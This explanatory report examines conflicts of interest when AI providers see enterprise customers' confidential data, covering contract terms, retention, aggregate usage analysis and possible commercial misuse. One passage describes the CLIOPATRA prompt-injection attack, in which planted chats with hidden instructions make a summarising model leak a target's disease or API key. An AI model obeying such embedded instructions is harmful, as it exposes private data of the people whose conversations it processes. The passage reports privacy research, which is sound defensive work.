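# Conflicts of interest when AI providers see their enterprise customers' sensitive data

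## What the conflict of interest is

Many businesses now do part of their work through AI models that run on another company's computers. That company regularly receives unpublished work in the questions employees type and the files they upload, including source code, deal documents, research drafts and trading ideas. The largest of these providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also sell finished products and do their own research, so a customer's material can be useful to them for purposes other than serving that customer.

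A software firm preparing a new code editor might use an AI model from a provider that sells a coding tool to the same buyers. One of the firm's engineers pastes several thousand lines of unreleased code into the model to find a bug, and a product manager uploads next year's product plan and asks for a shorter version. Even if nobody at the provider opens either document, the firm has given its code and plans to a rival and now depends on the rival's promise not to use them.

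AI providers already compete with their customers in the market for coding tools. Cursor, a coding app, runs largely on Anthropic's models, and in February 2025 Anthropic launched a direct competitor, Claude Code. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Cursor, Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares and together hold over 70% of the market.

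The worry became a public issue in 2026. In February, Anthropic released tools for legal and financial work, fields in which some of its customers sell software. In June, it began keeping all chats with its most powerful models for 30 days (Forlini, 2026, *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). In July, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Palantir chief executive Alex Karp warned companies that they risked losing their know-how to AI labs. A dispute over work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, extended the argument to research ideas.

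### Duty and temptation

Much of the careful writing on conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had financial ties to drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report, describes a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence how someone looks after a primary one. The primary interest might be a patient's welfare, and the secondary interest is usually money, though the chapter also lists professional advancement and recognition. The conflict exists "whether or not a particular individual or institution is actually influenced".

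*Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (Rodwin, 2018), a law review article, finds the medical definition too loose and offers a stricter one. Rodwin argues that in legal usage, a person has a conflict of interest only if they have an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also have incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach it. Without the obligation, there are only conflicting interests, which are part of ordinary life. An organisation can also have a conflict of interest if it performs two conflicting roles. Rodwin's example is an institution that evaluates a medicine while earning money from its sale.

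Under either definition, a conflict of interest is not misconduct. The National Academies argue for judging the situation rather than motives because outsiders can rarely establish why an institution made a decision, and people competent to judge the decision may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The software firm has the same problem if its supplier releases a similar feature six months later, because the firm cannot tell from the feature where the idea came from.

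Rodwin's definition is more useful here because it requires asking what an AI provider owes its customers. Competing with them does not in itself breach a duty. Brookings applies the phrase "conflict of interest" more widely, to any company that supplies a key input to its customers and also uses that input to compete with them. Its main concern is that the supplier will cut off rivals, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it ended access for Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI was about to buy. Denial of access is a real danger, but it is separate from the misuse of information a customer has confided.

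AI providers have a contractual duty to keep their business customers' data confidential. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, everything a business customer sends and receives (called "customer content" in contracts) is the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may use this content only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract, may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it, and may not train models on it. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI may use customer content only as needed to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It may not use the content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees.

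These duties demand much less than those of a lawyer or trustee, who must act for the client's benefit. Neither company promises loyalty, and both remain free to enter a customer's market. Anthropic's terms, however, bar customers from using the service to build a competing product.

At least three of the provider's interests compete with the duty. Customers' real work shows where a model fails and what expert work looks like, which would help the provider build better models. It also shows which tasks businesses will pay to automate, which would help the provider choose new products. And the unpublished ideas in a scientist's prompts could bring the provider credit for a discovery. Research credit is less obviously a commercial interest than the other two, but the National Academies' definition covers it, and Rodwin, who resists calling every intellectual commitment a conflict, still counts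 honour among the rewards that can create one. All three are respectable aims for a technology company, and they are a problem only because customer content could serve them. OpenAI's terms for US government buyers come close to describing this problem, since they bar using customer content "otherwise for commercial advantage", words that its standard agreement lacks.

Dinneen and Vagle (2026), in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, argue that labs have strong incentives to learn their customers' businesses and then compete with them, but write that it is unclear whether or to what extent labs do so. The labs say they do not. When Syed Mohiuddin, Anthropic's head of healthcare, was asked about this at an investors' event in the summer of 2026, he called the question fair because Anthropic both develops models and sells its own applications, Semafor reported.

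### Who handles the data

The simplest arrangement has two parties. The provider, or lab, develops a model and runs it for others, and the enterprise customer is an organisation that uses the model under business terms. Often a third company acts as an intermediary.

The provider may be a cloud reseller. Businesses can buy Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, where the cloud company hosts and manages the service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that Anthropic then has no access to the customer's inputs and outputs, except for "Covered Models", whose traffic it may retain and review for safety. Who can see the data has changed within a single year. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that when Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon send their prompts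 and the model's answers to Anthropic, which no earlier model on Bedrock had required. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now labels that mode "legacy" and describes another in which AWS does any human review itself and does not share the content with the model's maker.

A reseller can keep a customer's material away from the lab that built the model, but the reseller may also have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, hosts Claude on Vertex AI and also makes the rival Gemini models and coding tools built on them.

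The company in between may instead build an application on top of the labs' models. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models. In 2025 it added models from Anthropic and Google, after its own tests on legal tasks showed that no single model was best at everything. It now routes tasks across all three labs, as *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) describes, so a merger agreement that a law firm uploads to Harvey could reach any of them. The law firm has a contract with Harvey, which has its own contracts with the labs. Anthropic's commercial terms treat whatever a customer's users submit as that customer's content, so Anthropic promises confidentiality to Harvey, not to the law firm.

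Harvey also has something to lose, because the instructions and workflows it sends with each document are much of what it sells, and Anthropic now has legal products too.

### Consumer and business terms

OpenAI's promises about customer data depend on the type of account. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover services for individuals, allow the company to use content to "develop, and improve" those services, though users can opt out of training. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the customer agrees. These products include ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise, the editions for healthcare, universities and teachers, and the API, which lets a customer's own software call a model.

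Anthropic's consumer terms cover individual use of its paid Pro and Max plans as well as its Free plan, including use of Claude Code through those plans. An engineer who debugs an employer's code on a personal subscription therefore sends that code under consumer terms, whatever terms the employer has negotiated. Those consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, let Anthropic train on material from users who have opted out of training if they give feedback on it or it is flagged for safety review. Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, if someone opens an account with a work email address, OpenAI may move it into the employer's business account after giving notice.

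Business customers can also waive the protection. In Anthropic's Development Partner Program, customers turn on a setting that lets Anthropic train on their data. Both labs' business terms also let the labs freely use any feedback a customer chooses to send.

### Storing, reading, training and aggregate learning

When a company asks what happens to its data, the answer is often about only one of four different things.

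Storing data means keeping a copy after the answer has been sent. A program may delete a stored prompt before anyone opens it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days so that automated systems can look for abuse. For most of OpenAI's models, Amazon keeps only the traffic flagged by a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. Storage matters mainly because the data could later be used or disclosed under a new policy or a court order, or stolen in a break-in.

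The contracts let a provider's staff read customers' text when they need to, and safety reviewers sometimes do. Those who read it may still remember it after the customer has it deleted. Staff can also learn about a customer's business without opening a log. Labs send engineers to help large customers set up their systems, and Semafor observed that to a suspicious eye this "looks a lot like reconnaissance".

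Training a model on a customer's text changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The model may then reproduce parts of the text or apply a method it contained for any user, including the customer's competitors. The labs' promises are clearest about training. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page says that OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default, and Anthropic's commercial terms forbid it. These restrictions don't cover fine-tuning, in which a lab adapts a model with one customer's data for that customer's sole use.

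Aggregate learning means drawing conclusions from patterns across many customers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, is a well-documented example. The researchers linked about 17.4 million de-identified ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 1,764 organisations to the job titles of the people who wrote them. A classifier also sorted some 8.7 million messages from 973 of the organisations by the kind of work involved. The researchers read no individual customers' messages for the study and published only aggregate results. They still learned a good deal, including that marketing and communications workers send more messages than executives and that early-career staff send many more than senior ones.

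A rival could not learn from any of this what any one customer is building. But a more detailed table of the same sort, showing which tasks lawyers or bankers repeat most often, would be useful to a lab deciding what to sell next. OpenAI treats some aggregate figures as commercially sensitive. The study's section on public companies uses a random sample of accounts to limit what it discloses about OpenAI's enterprise business.

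A promise to limit one of these practices does little to limit the others. For example, a provider could delete every prompt immediately but keep a count of the kinds of task the prompts contained, or store prompts for a month without training on them. The contracts are least clear about aggregate learning. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI may run business data through classifiers partly to understand how customers use its services. Dinneen and Vagle point out that both labs define customer content as inputs and outputs, which leaves it unclear whether the labels and summaries a lab derives from them also count.

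### Misuse and theft

Customers also worry about hackers, and providers describe their defences against hackers in more detail than their other safeguards. OpenAI tells business customers that it encrypts their data in storage and in transit, and that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of a company's security controls. But a provider with excellent security could still misuse data it lawfully holds, by using it for a purpose the customer never agreed to. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the provider's systems must decrypt a prompt before the model can process it.

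An employee who copies a customer's files for private gain falls somewhere between the two cases. The employee is stealing from the customer and probably breaking the provider's rules, so the theft is weak evidence of what the provider intends. Anthropic's commercial terms still make the company responsible to the customer for what its staff do with confidential information.

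## What a provider can see, store and infer

Every prompt is readable on the provider's machines, at least briefly. How long the provider keeps the text varies widely, even between functions of the same service. The provider also collects data about each request, and it can infer things from many requests together that no single request contains.

### The path of a request

Suppose an engineer at a software firm sends several thousand lines of unreleased code to a model through OpenAI's API. The firm's computer encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. Anyone tapping the connection can tell that the firm is contacting OpenAI and roughly how much it is sending but can't read the code.

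That protection ends when the receiving server decrypts the request, and that server may not belong to OpenAI. OpenAI states in its developer guide to data controls that it uses a service from the network company Cloudflare so that requests to its dedicated US and European addresses are decrypted inside the chosen region. Cloudflare's machines may therefore hold the engineer's code in readable form before OpenAI's do.

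The code then goes to the machine that runs the model, where it stays in memory while the model works. No employee has to look at it, but someone with enough control over the machine could copy it, unless the provider uses hardware designed to prevent this.

Classifiers check the traffic for forbidden uses and label it. OpenAI also scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material. It keeps any suspected image for human review, regardless of the customer's retention settings.

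The model turns the prompt into large arrays of numbers, called key/value tensors, and uses them to generate each word of the answer. Many requests from one customer begin with the same long passage, such as a set of instructions or shared code, and saving the arrays avoids processing that passage again. OpenAI may keep them, encrypted, on the machine's local storage for up to 24 hours. The arrays derive from the customer's text and can remain stored after the answer is finished, although a reviewer could not skim them as text.

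Data from a request can also leave the provider's systems. If the engineer has connected the model to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to the data sent to the tool.

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to monitor for abuse. The logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier labels. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Logging makes it practical for staff to read customers' text, because a reviewer can search a log weeks after the text has gone from the machine's memory, where it lasts only seconds. Some customers can have their content excluded from the logs through zero data retention or similar arrangements, which require OpenAI's approval.

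The answer goes back to the engineer, again encrypted. Besides the log, the provider keeps "application state", OpenAI's name for data that a feature has to save to work. The amount depends on the endpoint, the address for a particular function of the API.

| Data | What it contains | How long OpenAI keeps it by default |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, answers, classifier labels | Up to 30 days for most functions |
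| Chat Completions endpoint | Text sent and received | No application state, with some exceptions |
| Responses endpoint | Text sent and received | At least 30 days |
| Saved conversations, uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs | Whatever the customer put in them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Assistants threads and vector stores | Past messages, documents indexed for search | Until 30 days after the customer deletes them |
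| Cached tensors | Numbers computed from a prompt | Up to 24 hours |
| System data | Account details, usage statistics, billing, support requests, output schemas | No period given |

If the engineer uses the Chat Completions endpoint, OpenAI normally keeps the code only in the abuse log and perhaps the cache. If the engineer uses the Responses endpoint, OpenAI also stores a copy for a month, unless the engineer's software switches storage off. For saved conversations, OpenAI keeps the abuse log until the customer deletes the conversation. It keeps neither a log nor a stored copy when a customer uses its audio transcription endpoint.

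OpenAI also lets business customers control the keys that encrypt their stored data. This gives customers control over the stored copies, but not over text while the model is processing it.

### Metadata and system data

The last row of the table covers system data, which OpenAI defines as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. OpenAI may store system data outside the region a customer has chosen for its content.

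Most of the metadata a provider sees is what any online service collects. It shows which employees use the service, how heavily, and when a team's use suddenly jumps. More surprisingly, it can also include output schemas. Software that calls a model often needs the answer in a fixed form, so the developer writes a schema that lists the fields to fill in. A bank's schema might have fields for a target company, an offer price and the date on which exclusive talks end. Anyone who read that schema would know what the bank's software was for, even without seeing the answers.

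Classifier labels are hard to categorize as either content or metadata. OpenAI calls them metadata "derived from" customer content and stores them in the abuse logs with that content. A single label may indicate only that a request concerned computer security, but a provider can roughly infer what a customer does from thousands of labels on its account.

### Anthropic and the cloud resellers

Anthropic keeps chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, the same period for which OpenAI keeps logs by default. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Anthropic staff, says that a small number of the company's employees can open conversations for limited purposes, such as enforcing its usage policy.

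When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, the same steps happen on different machines. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon receives the request, runs the model and stores whatever its rules require. Anthropic does not receive the text, except with models whose traffic it may review for safety. This helps a customer that worries about Anthropic, but not Amazon, as a competitor. Anthropic's published studies of business use also seem to exclude customers who buy through a reseller, because the studies cover only the "first-party" API, which Anthropic runs itself.

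### How a provider learns from millions of conversations

No company could employ enough people to read all its traffic, so providers have models read it. Anthropic has published the most detail about its method. It renamed its system from Clio to Anthropic Insights in 2026 (*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

An analyst begins with a sample of conversations and a question, such as what task the user wants done. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers the question in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. Another program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then uses these numbers to sort the answers into clusters. The system throws away any cluster that has too few conversations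 or too few separate accounts.

A larger Claude model then reads 50 answers from each remaining cluster, along with 50 similar answers from outside it, and writes a short title and a two-sentence description. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that reveals private information. The analyst sees only the clusters, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

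To test the safeguards, they had a model rate how much private information remained at each stage for 5,000 consumer conversations. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% after the first summary, and none of the final cluster descriptions. Private information included details that could identify a person or a small business.

But the test measured whether a reader could tell who had written something, and a company's secret may be valuable even without the company's name. If a chemist asked about an unpublished way to coat a battery electrode, the first summary could leave out the chemist, the employer and the product and still describe the coating. The cluster description would probably replace those details with a general phrase about battery materials, but the system still holds the first summary, and a small number of authorised staff can open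 individual records.

Anthropic also runs Clio for safety. These runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. They include some API traffic from businesses, though Anthropic exempts certain accounts, such as trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. There is good reason to allow tracing, since Anthropic can't ban a network of fake accounts without finding out which accounts belong to it. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and staff saw the coordinated abuse only when they looked at the accounts together.

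Anthropic promises in its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* that it never analyses a specific customer's behaviour when it uses Clio for research or to study its products. The safety runs show that it has the technical means to do so. Only the settings it chooses and its rules about who may see the results prevent it.

### Published studies of business use

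The 2024 paper left business customers out of its published results, but Anthropic's later reports on AI and the economy included them. In September 2025, Anthropic published its first analysis of what it called "a large fraction" of its first-party API traffic. The January 2026 edition used 1 million consumer conversations and 1 million enterprise API records from November 2025, according to the news site iAfrica. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) again drew 1 million from each source, all from a single week in February.

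The March results show how much a provider can learn about business without naming anyone. Two kinds of automated work, sales outreach and trading, had each at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. The sales work included researching potential clients and drafting cold emails. In the trading work, companies had Claude monitor markets or positions and propose specific investments. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic, up from 28% the previous August.

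Anthropic also compared the tasks with the wages of the people who normally do them. For every extra $10 an hour that US workers earn for a task, API customers were 2.8 percentage points more likely to choose Opus, which cost more than the other Claude models, and consumers were 1.5 points more likely. These figures are evidence of what businesses will pay for. By June, Anthropic (2026) was sampling often enough to follow usage hour by hour, although it released the API results only as monthly totals.

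OpenAI's study of ChatGPT Enterprise messages sorted them into fixed categories, whereas Clio lets a model write its own descriptions. Fixed categories are less likely to let a stray detail from a message into the results, but they limit the researchers to patterns they thought to look for.

Outsiders have had much less access to this material. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford and Oxford, and the AI evaluator METR, design their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only clusters and totals, not the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), all the data came from individuals' accounts, and none from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

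### Private details in the summaries

Published summaries of conversations leak secrets most easily by quoting them. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as made-up email addresses, in 3,000 synthetic conversations and then clustered the conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from the conversations, they included planted strings for 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. None appeared when Mehta published only summaries of clusters with at least 25 conversations and automatically blanked out anything that looked like an identifier. This second result is weaker evidence of protection than it seems, because the blanking program had patterns for the planted strings and would miss a secret described in ordinary words.

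Clio doesn't quote conversations, which makes it harder to attack. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built and attacked a local copy of it in *CLIOPATRA*. Their attacker knows a little about a target, such as age, sex and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's disease. The attacker writes a chat that mentions these facts, so that it will land in the same cluster as the target's chat, and hides instructions in it telling the summarising model to reveal the disease. If the system requires 50 chats in a cluster, the attacker submits 49 copies. The target's chat is the 50th, so the system publishes a description of the cluster, which reveals the disease.

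The test used 100 invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset. With the most vulnerable models running the system, the attacker could name the disease with near certainty in 65% of cases. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed Clio's instructions, the figure was 17%. It fell further as the dataset grew. Among 100,000 chats, even an attacker who knew five symptoms exposed only 2% of targets, though every one of those guesses was right.

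One of their tests was closer to a business customer's worries. The target chats were requests for an app for a named company, and they contained an API key, a password that lets software use another service. An attacker who knew the company and the type of app recovered the key from 56% of the chats. The chats included an instruction that the key appear exactly as written, which probably helped it survive the first summary. Annamalai and colleagues tested Clio's final privacy check separately on the medical chats, and it caught none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease.

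Anthropic considers such an attack possible but highly impractical. It announces the dates of a sample only after a study is over, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant the chats, and the planted chats would have to be randomly selected from an enormous volume of traffic. Staff also read every cluster before outside researchers receive it. At Anthropic's request, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the clusters it planned to publish. They couldn't identify any, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit assumed too weak an attacker, since the growing use of outside researchers gives more people both the motive and the knowledge to plant chats. The drop to 2% supports Anthropic's view that scale protects most people, but a company with one very valuable secret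 may not be reassured.

Anthropic's description of the risks it guards against includes an outsider "finding a recognizable company's unannounced product plans" but expressly excludes Anthropic's own internal use of the system. The attacks and the audit therefore concern what outsiders can extract from the published results. The provider already holds the conversations and does not need an attack to obtain them.

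### Adding noise

Removing names and setting minimum sizes are rules of thumb. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It requires that the published result be almost as likely whether or not any one record was in the data. Formally, if *x* and *x′* are datasets that differ by a single record and *M* is the method that produces the result, then for every set of possible results *E*:

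Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ

The number ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. When ε is 1, one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most about 2.7, ignoring δ. When ε is 25, the limit is about 72 billion, which provides almost no formal protection.

*Urania*, a Google Research system (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), applies this to chat summaries. A model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list. The system adds random noise when it counts the keywords, measures the cluster sizes and places the clusters. Another model writes each summary from only the most common keywords, so a hidden instruction in a conversation, of the kind used against Clio, can't reach it.

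Urania's privacy protections reduce the detail in its results. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those that a simplified version of Clio found in the same conversations. The overlap score fell from 0.723 at the weakest privacy setting to 0.078 at the strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to about 300. A model acting as judge nevertheless chose Urania's summaries over the simplified Clio's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, perhaps because they were more concise, though it gave both very low scores.

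When Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on Urania with ε set to 25, which is far too weak for normal use, 48% of the attacker's confident guesses were right with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. In practice, the noise gives more protection than the formula guarantees.

Differential privacy gives a business limited protection. Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, but a company may send thousands about the same project. The guarantee also assumes that whoever holds the original records is honest. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), a newer method of the same type, makes this assumption explicit by assigning the records to a "trusted curator". Here the curator would be the AI provider, the party the customer doubts. The noise also hides individuals while preserving the broad patterns that a provider would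 want for planning products.

### An invented example: the merger

Halden Pumps, an imaginary manufacturer, is secretly negotiating to buy a smaller rival. Halden, its bank and its law firm all use the same AI provider, each under its own contract. One week, a manager at Halden asks the model what it would cost to run a single pension scheme for 6,000 people. An analyst at the bank uploads a spreadsheet that compares a dozen pump makers and asks for help with a broken formula. A junior lawyer asks which countries require advance notice of a takeover if the two companies have combined sales of $2.1 billion. Nobody mentions the target, and each request would look routine by itself.

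But all three files carry the code name "Project Heron". Anyone who connects them can identify the other company with simple arithmetic. Halden's annual report lists sales of $1.6 billion and a staff of 4,500, so the other company must have sales of about $500 million and some 1,500 employees. Only one firm in the bank's spreadsheet fits. Dinneen and Vagle point out that linked prompts from many employees of one company could reveal more than any one of those employees can access. Here the linked files come from three customers, and the manager who asked about pensions may not know there is a deal.

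Some of the usual safeguards would protect Halden much better than others. Deleting the logs after 30 days wouldn't help, because everything happened within a week. Stripping out names would remove the code name but could leave the figures. A research run of Clio would do much better, because it would put the three questions in unrelated clusters on pensions, valuation and competition law, each with many other customers' questions, and nothing would link them. A system that kept the link to accounts, as Clio's safety runs do, would preserve enough for someone to piece the deal together. Metadata alone would show little more than a busy week at three firms that are often busy, unless the bank's software had also sent a schema with a field for the exchange ratio of two companies' shares.

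Halden might also be lucky. If the law firm used another lab's model, or the bank bought its access through a cloud company, no single provider would hold all three pieces. Using the material this way would also breach the provider's contracts, and there is no public evidence that any provider has done it. Someone would first have to think of looking, and a human reader would almost certainly miss three related questions among millions. A model could search far more cheaply. At the prices in the Clio paper, a first pass over 100,000 conversations would cost about $50.

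## How a provider could profit from customers' data

Searching customers' text is cheap, but a provider's earnings from it would depend on how it used the results. Six uses are plausible, and they differ in the data they need, who benefits and what a customer might notice.

| Use | Data needed | Who gains | What the customer might notice | Known instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Large volumes of prompts, answers and corrections | The lab and all its users, including the customer's rivals | Very little, unless the model repeats a distinctive passage | Yes, with notice, before 2023; none known against current business terms |
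| Building tests, tuning products | A few hundred real tasks with expert corrections | The lab's research and product teams | Nothing | Labs build tests openly with some customers; no covert reuse known |
| Choosing products | Counts of tasks by job or industry | The lab's product teams | A rival product that may have an innocent origin | Labs publish such counts; nothing shows that a launch followed from them |
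| Pricing and negotiation | Billing records, or the customer's own bargaining notes | The lab's sales team | A hard bargain | Hard bargaining, but no sign that labs used content |
| Acquisitions | A start-up's traffic, code or plans | The lab as buyer | A well-timed offer | Hypothetical; no instance found |
| Trading | A few confidential documents at the right moment | The lab, a partner or an employee | Nothing, though brokers keep records | Hypothetical; no instance found |

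### Training on content

Training a model on customers' content would take a lot of text. The most useful text would often be employees' corrections of the model's mistakes, because each correction pairs a bad answer with a better one.

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes training the model on prompts that customers had typed into a test page for the API. A notice on the page warned them that their prompts could be used this way. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on API data by default. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has since trained on business customers' content without permission.

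A breach would be hard to spot. Dinneen and Vagle point out that only the labs know what goes into a training run, so a customer would have to infer misuse from the finished model. To check, a company could plant a made-up detail in its files and ask each new model about it. But a model can learn a method from the files without repeating their wording, and the planted detail wouldn't reveal that.

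### Building tests and tuning products

A lab can also use customers' data to improve its products without putting customers' text into a model. Dinneen and Vagle list several ways, including writing benchmarks, training separate classifiers, deciding which model handles which request, and adjusting the system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). They doubt that the labs' contracts clearly forbid all of these.

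Suppose lawyers at forty firms keep correcting the same mistake that a provider's model makes about indemnity clauses. An engineer at the provider who read the corrections could write a test for the mistake and fix the system prompt of the provider's own legal product in an afternoon. The product would then handle indemnity clauses better, and nobody outside the company could tell that the improvement came from customers' corrections.

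The research group Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that labs usually pay between $200 and $2,000 for a single training task. At those prices, copying 300 tasks from one customer's work would save a lab between $60,000 and $600,000, which is very little for a company of its size. Copying from thousands of customers would save far more, but more employees would know about it.

Some customers help produce such tests. OpenAI says it built tests for John Deere, the tractor maker, from hundreds of real examples that Deere's experts had reviewed. The contract determines whether a lab may reuse tests like these elsewhere.

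### Choosing which products to launch

A provider needs much less detail to decide what to build. In OpenAI's study of business use, Chatterji and colleagues found that the amount of text ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and that roughly half the growth came from existing customers. They also matched accounts to the financial records of 417 listed companies. A planner with access to the underlying tables could see which kinds of company were using the product more, and for what.

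Chavez (2026), in *Big AI doesn't care about your data anymore*, uses the study to argue that customers have been worrying about the wrong thing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, it promised that its models "don't learn from your usage". Chavez, who runs a company that sells privacy software, replies, "The models don't. The company does." The study supports the claim that OpenAI learns about its customers as a group, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose a product because of what it learned.

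The best-known case of a lab entering a customer's market is Anthropic's launch of Claude Code, which competes with Cursor. The launch can be explained without private data, since programmers were already writing code with Anthropic's models, as Brookings notes, and anyone could see that Cursor was popular. Usage data may also have helped Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) calls for a legal ban on providers using customers' data to build "copycat products". Enforcing that ban would raise the same difficulty, because someone would have to prove where an idea came from.

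### Pricing, acquisitions and trading

A supplier that knows how much a customer depends on it can charge more. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic has taken a hard line on discounts for customers that have used up their prepaid tokens (the small pieces of text by which labs charge), and OpenAI has seen a chance to be more flexible. Anthropic can identify these customers from its billing records alone, as an electricity company could. It would be more troubling if a customer's purchasing department used Claude to compare the two labs' offers and draft a reply, because Anthropic would then hold a document that might state the most the customer was willing to pay. There is no evidence that a lab has looked at such a document.

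Labs also buy companies. Ramzanali and Wheeler write that OpenAI has bought makers of coding, personal finance and health applications. SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, signalled in spring 2026 that it would probably buy Cursor. A lab that supplies a start-up can see the start-up's traffic grow week by week, perhaps before outside investors hear of it, and may also hold its source code. This information would help the lab decide which companies to buy and how much to offer, although public information is often enough.

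Trading on customers' information takes less data than the other ways to profit from it. In the hypothetical merger between Halden Pumps and its rival, three routine files were enough to identify the target. If the target had listed shares and Halden bid 30% above the market price, someone who had bought $1 million of the shares beforehand would gain $300,000. That sum would matter far more to an employee than to a lab, so the culprit is more likely to be one person acting alone. Such a trade would leave better evidence than most other misuse, because brokers record who bought what and when.

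A lab could also trade on aggregate data about its customers' queries. If the number of hedge funds asking about one lender's solvency tripled in a day, that count would be valuable even though it wouldn't reveal any single fund's position.

### Replacement through knowledge acquisition

Dinneen and Vagle use the phrase "replacement through knowledge acquisition" for when a lab extracts information from a customer's use of its models, then develops products that compete with the customer's. They consider software and law firms the most vulnerable, because what their employees type into a model is close to what the firms sell. They also consider investment strategies exposed. In the longer run, they expect the danger to reach manufacturing, where robots licensed from an AI company could record how a factory works.

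A provider could profit from customers' data openly or covertly. It could either store the data for a later training run or use continual learning, in which a model updates itself as it works.

| | Stored data | Continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | Customers agree to let the lab keep and train on their data, willingly or because they need the model | Customers accept a model that learns from their work as they use it |
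| **Covert** | The lab breaks or sidesteps its contract and trains the next version on stored text | The model learns from customers' work without their knowledge, and the lab need not keep the text |

Labs now train models in separate runs, and the parameters of each released version stay largely fixed. To train on customers' text, a lab must therefore keep it until the next run. With continual learning, the model would update as customers use it, so a lab could delete every prompt immediately, as promised, and still keep what the model had learned from it.

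The open versions may be harmless. For example, a bank might share its data in return for payment or a model specialised in its own work. Such deals become coercive when one lab's model is so much better than the others that customers can't realistically refuse. Dinneen and Vagle see an early sign of this in Fable 5, which Anthropic doesn't offer to customers that insist on zero data retention. Anthropic says it needs the stored data for safety and doesn't train on it, so this isn't an example of replacement, but it does show that a lab with a very good model can tighten its terms.

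The scheme is narrower than Dinneen and Vagle's own definition because both columns of the table concern training. Their definition includes summaries of customers' behaviour as information a lab could exploit, and a product manager can act on a summary without training a model.

They are also cautious about how far replacement could go, because much of what makes a firm good at its work may be tacit knowledge that its staff never write down, so a lab couldn't reconstruct it from their prompts. The hedge fund Bridgewater published a test of this in June 2026. On six document-sorting tasks that its investment staff find easy, leading commercial models were right only about half the time, and they stayed below 80% even with instructions from Bridgewater's experts. An open-weight model trained on examples that the experts had labelled reached 84.7%. The examples conveyed some of the judgement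 that the experts couldn't put into instructions. A lab that saw only ordinary prompts would probably miss this knowledge, but it might learn some of it by collecting thousands of expert corrections.

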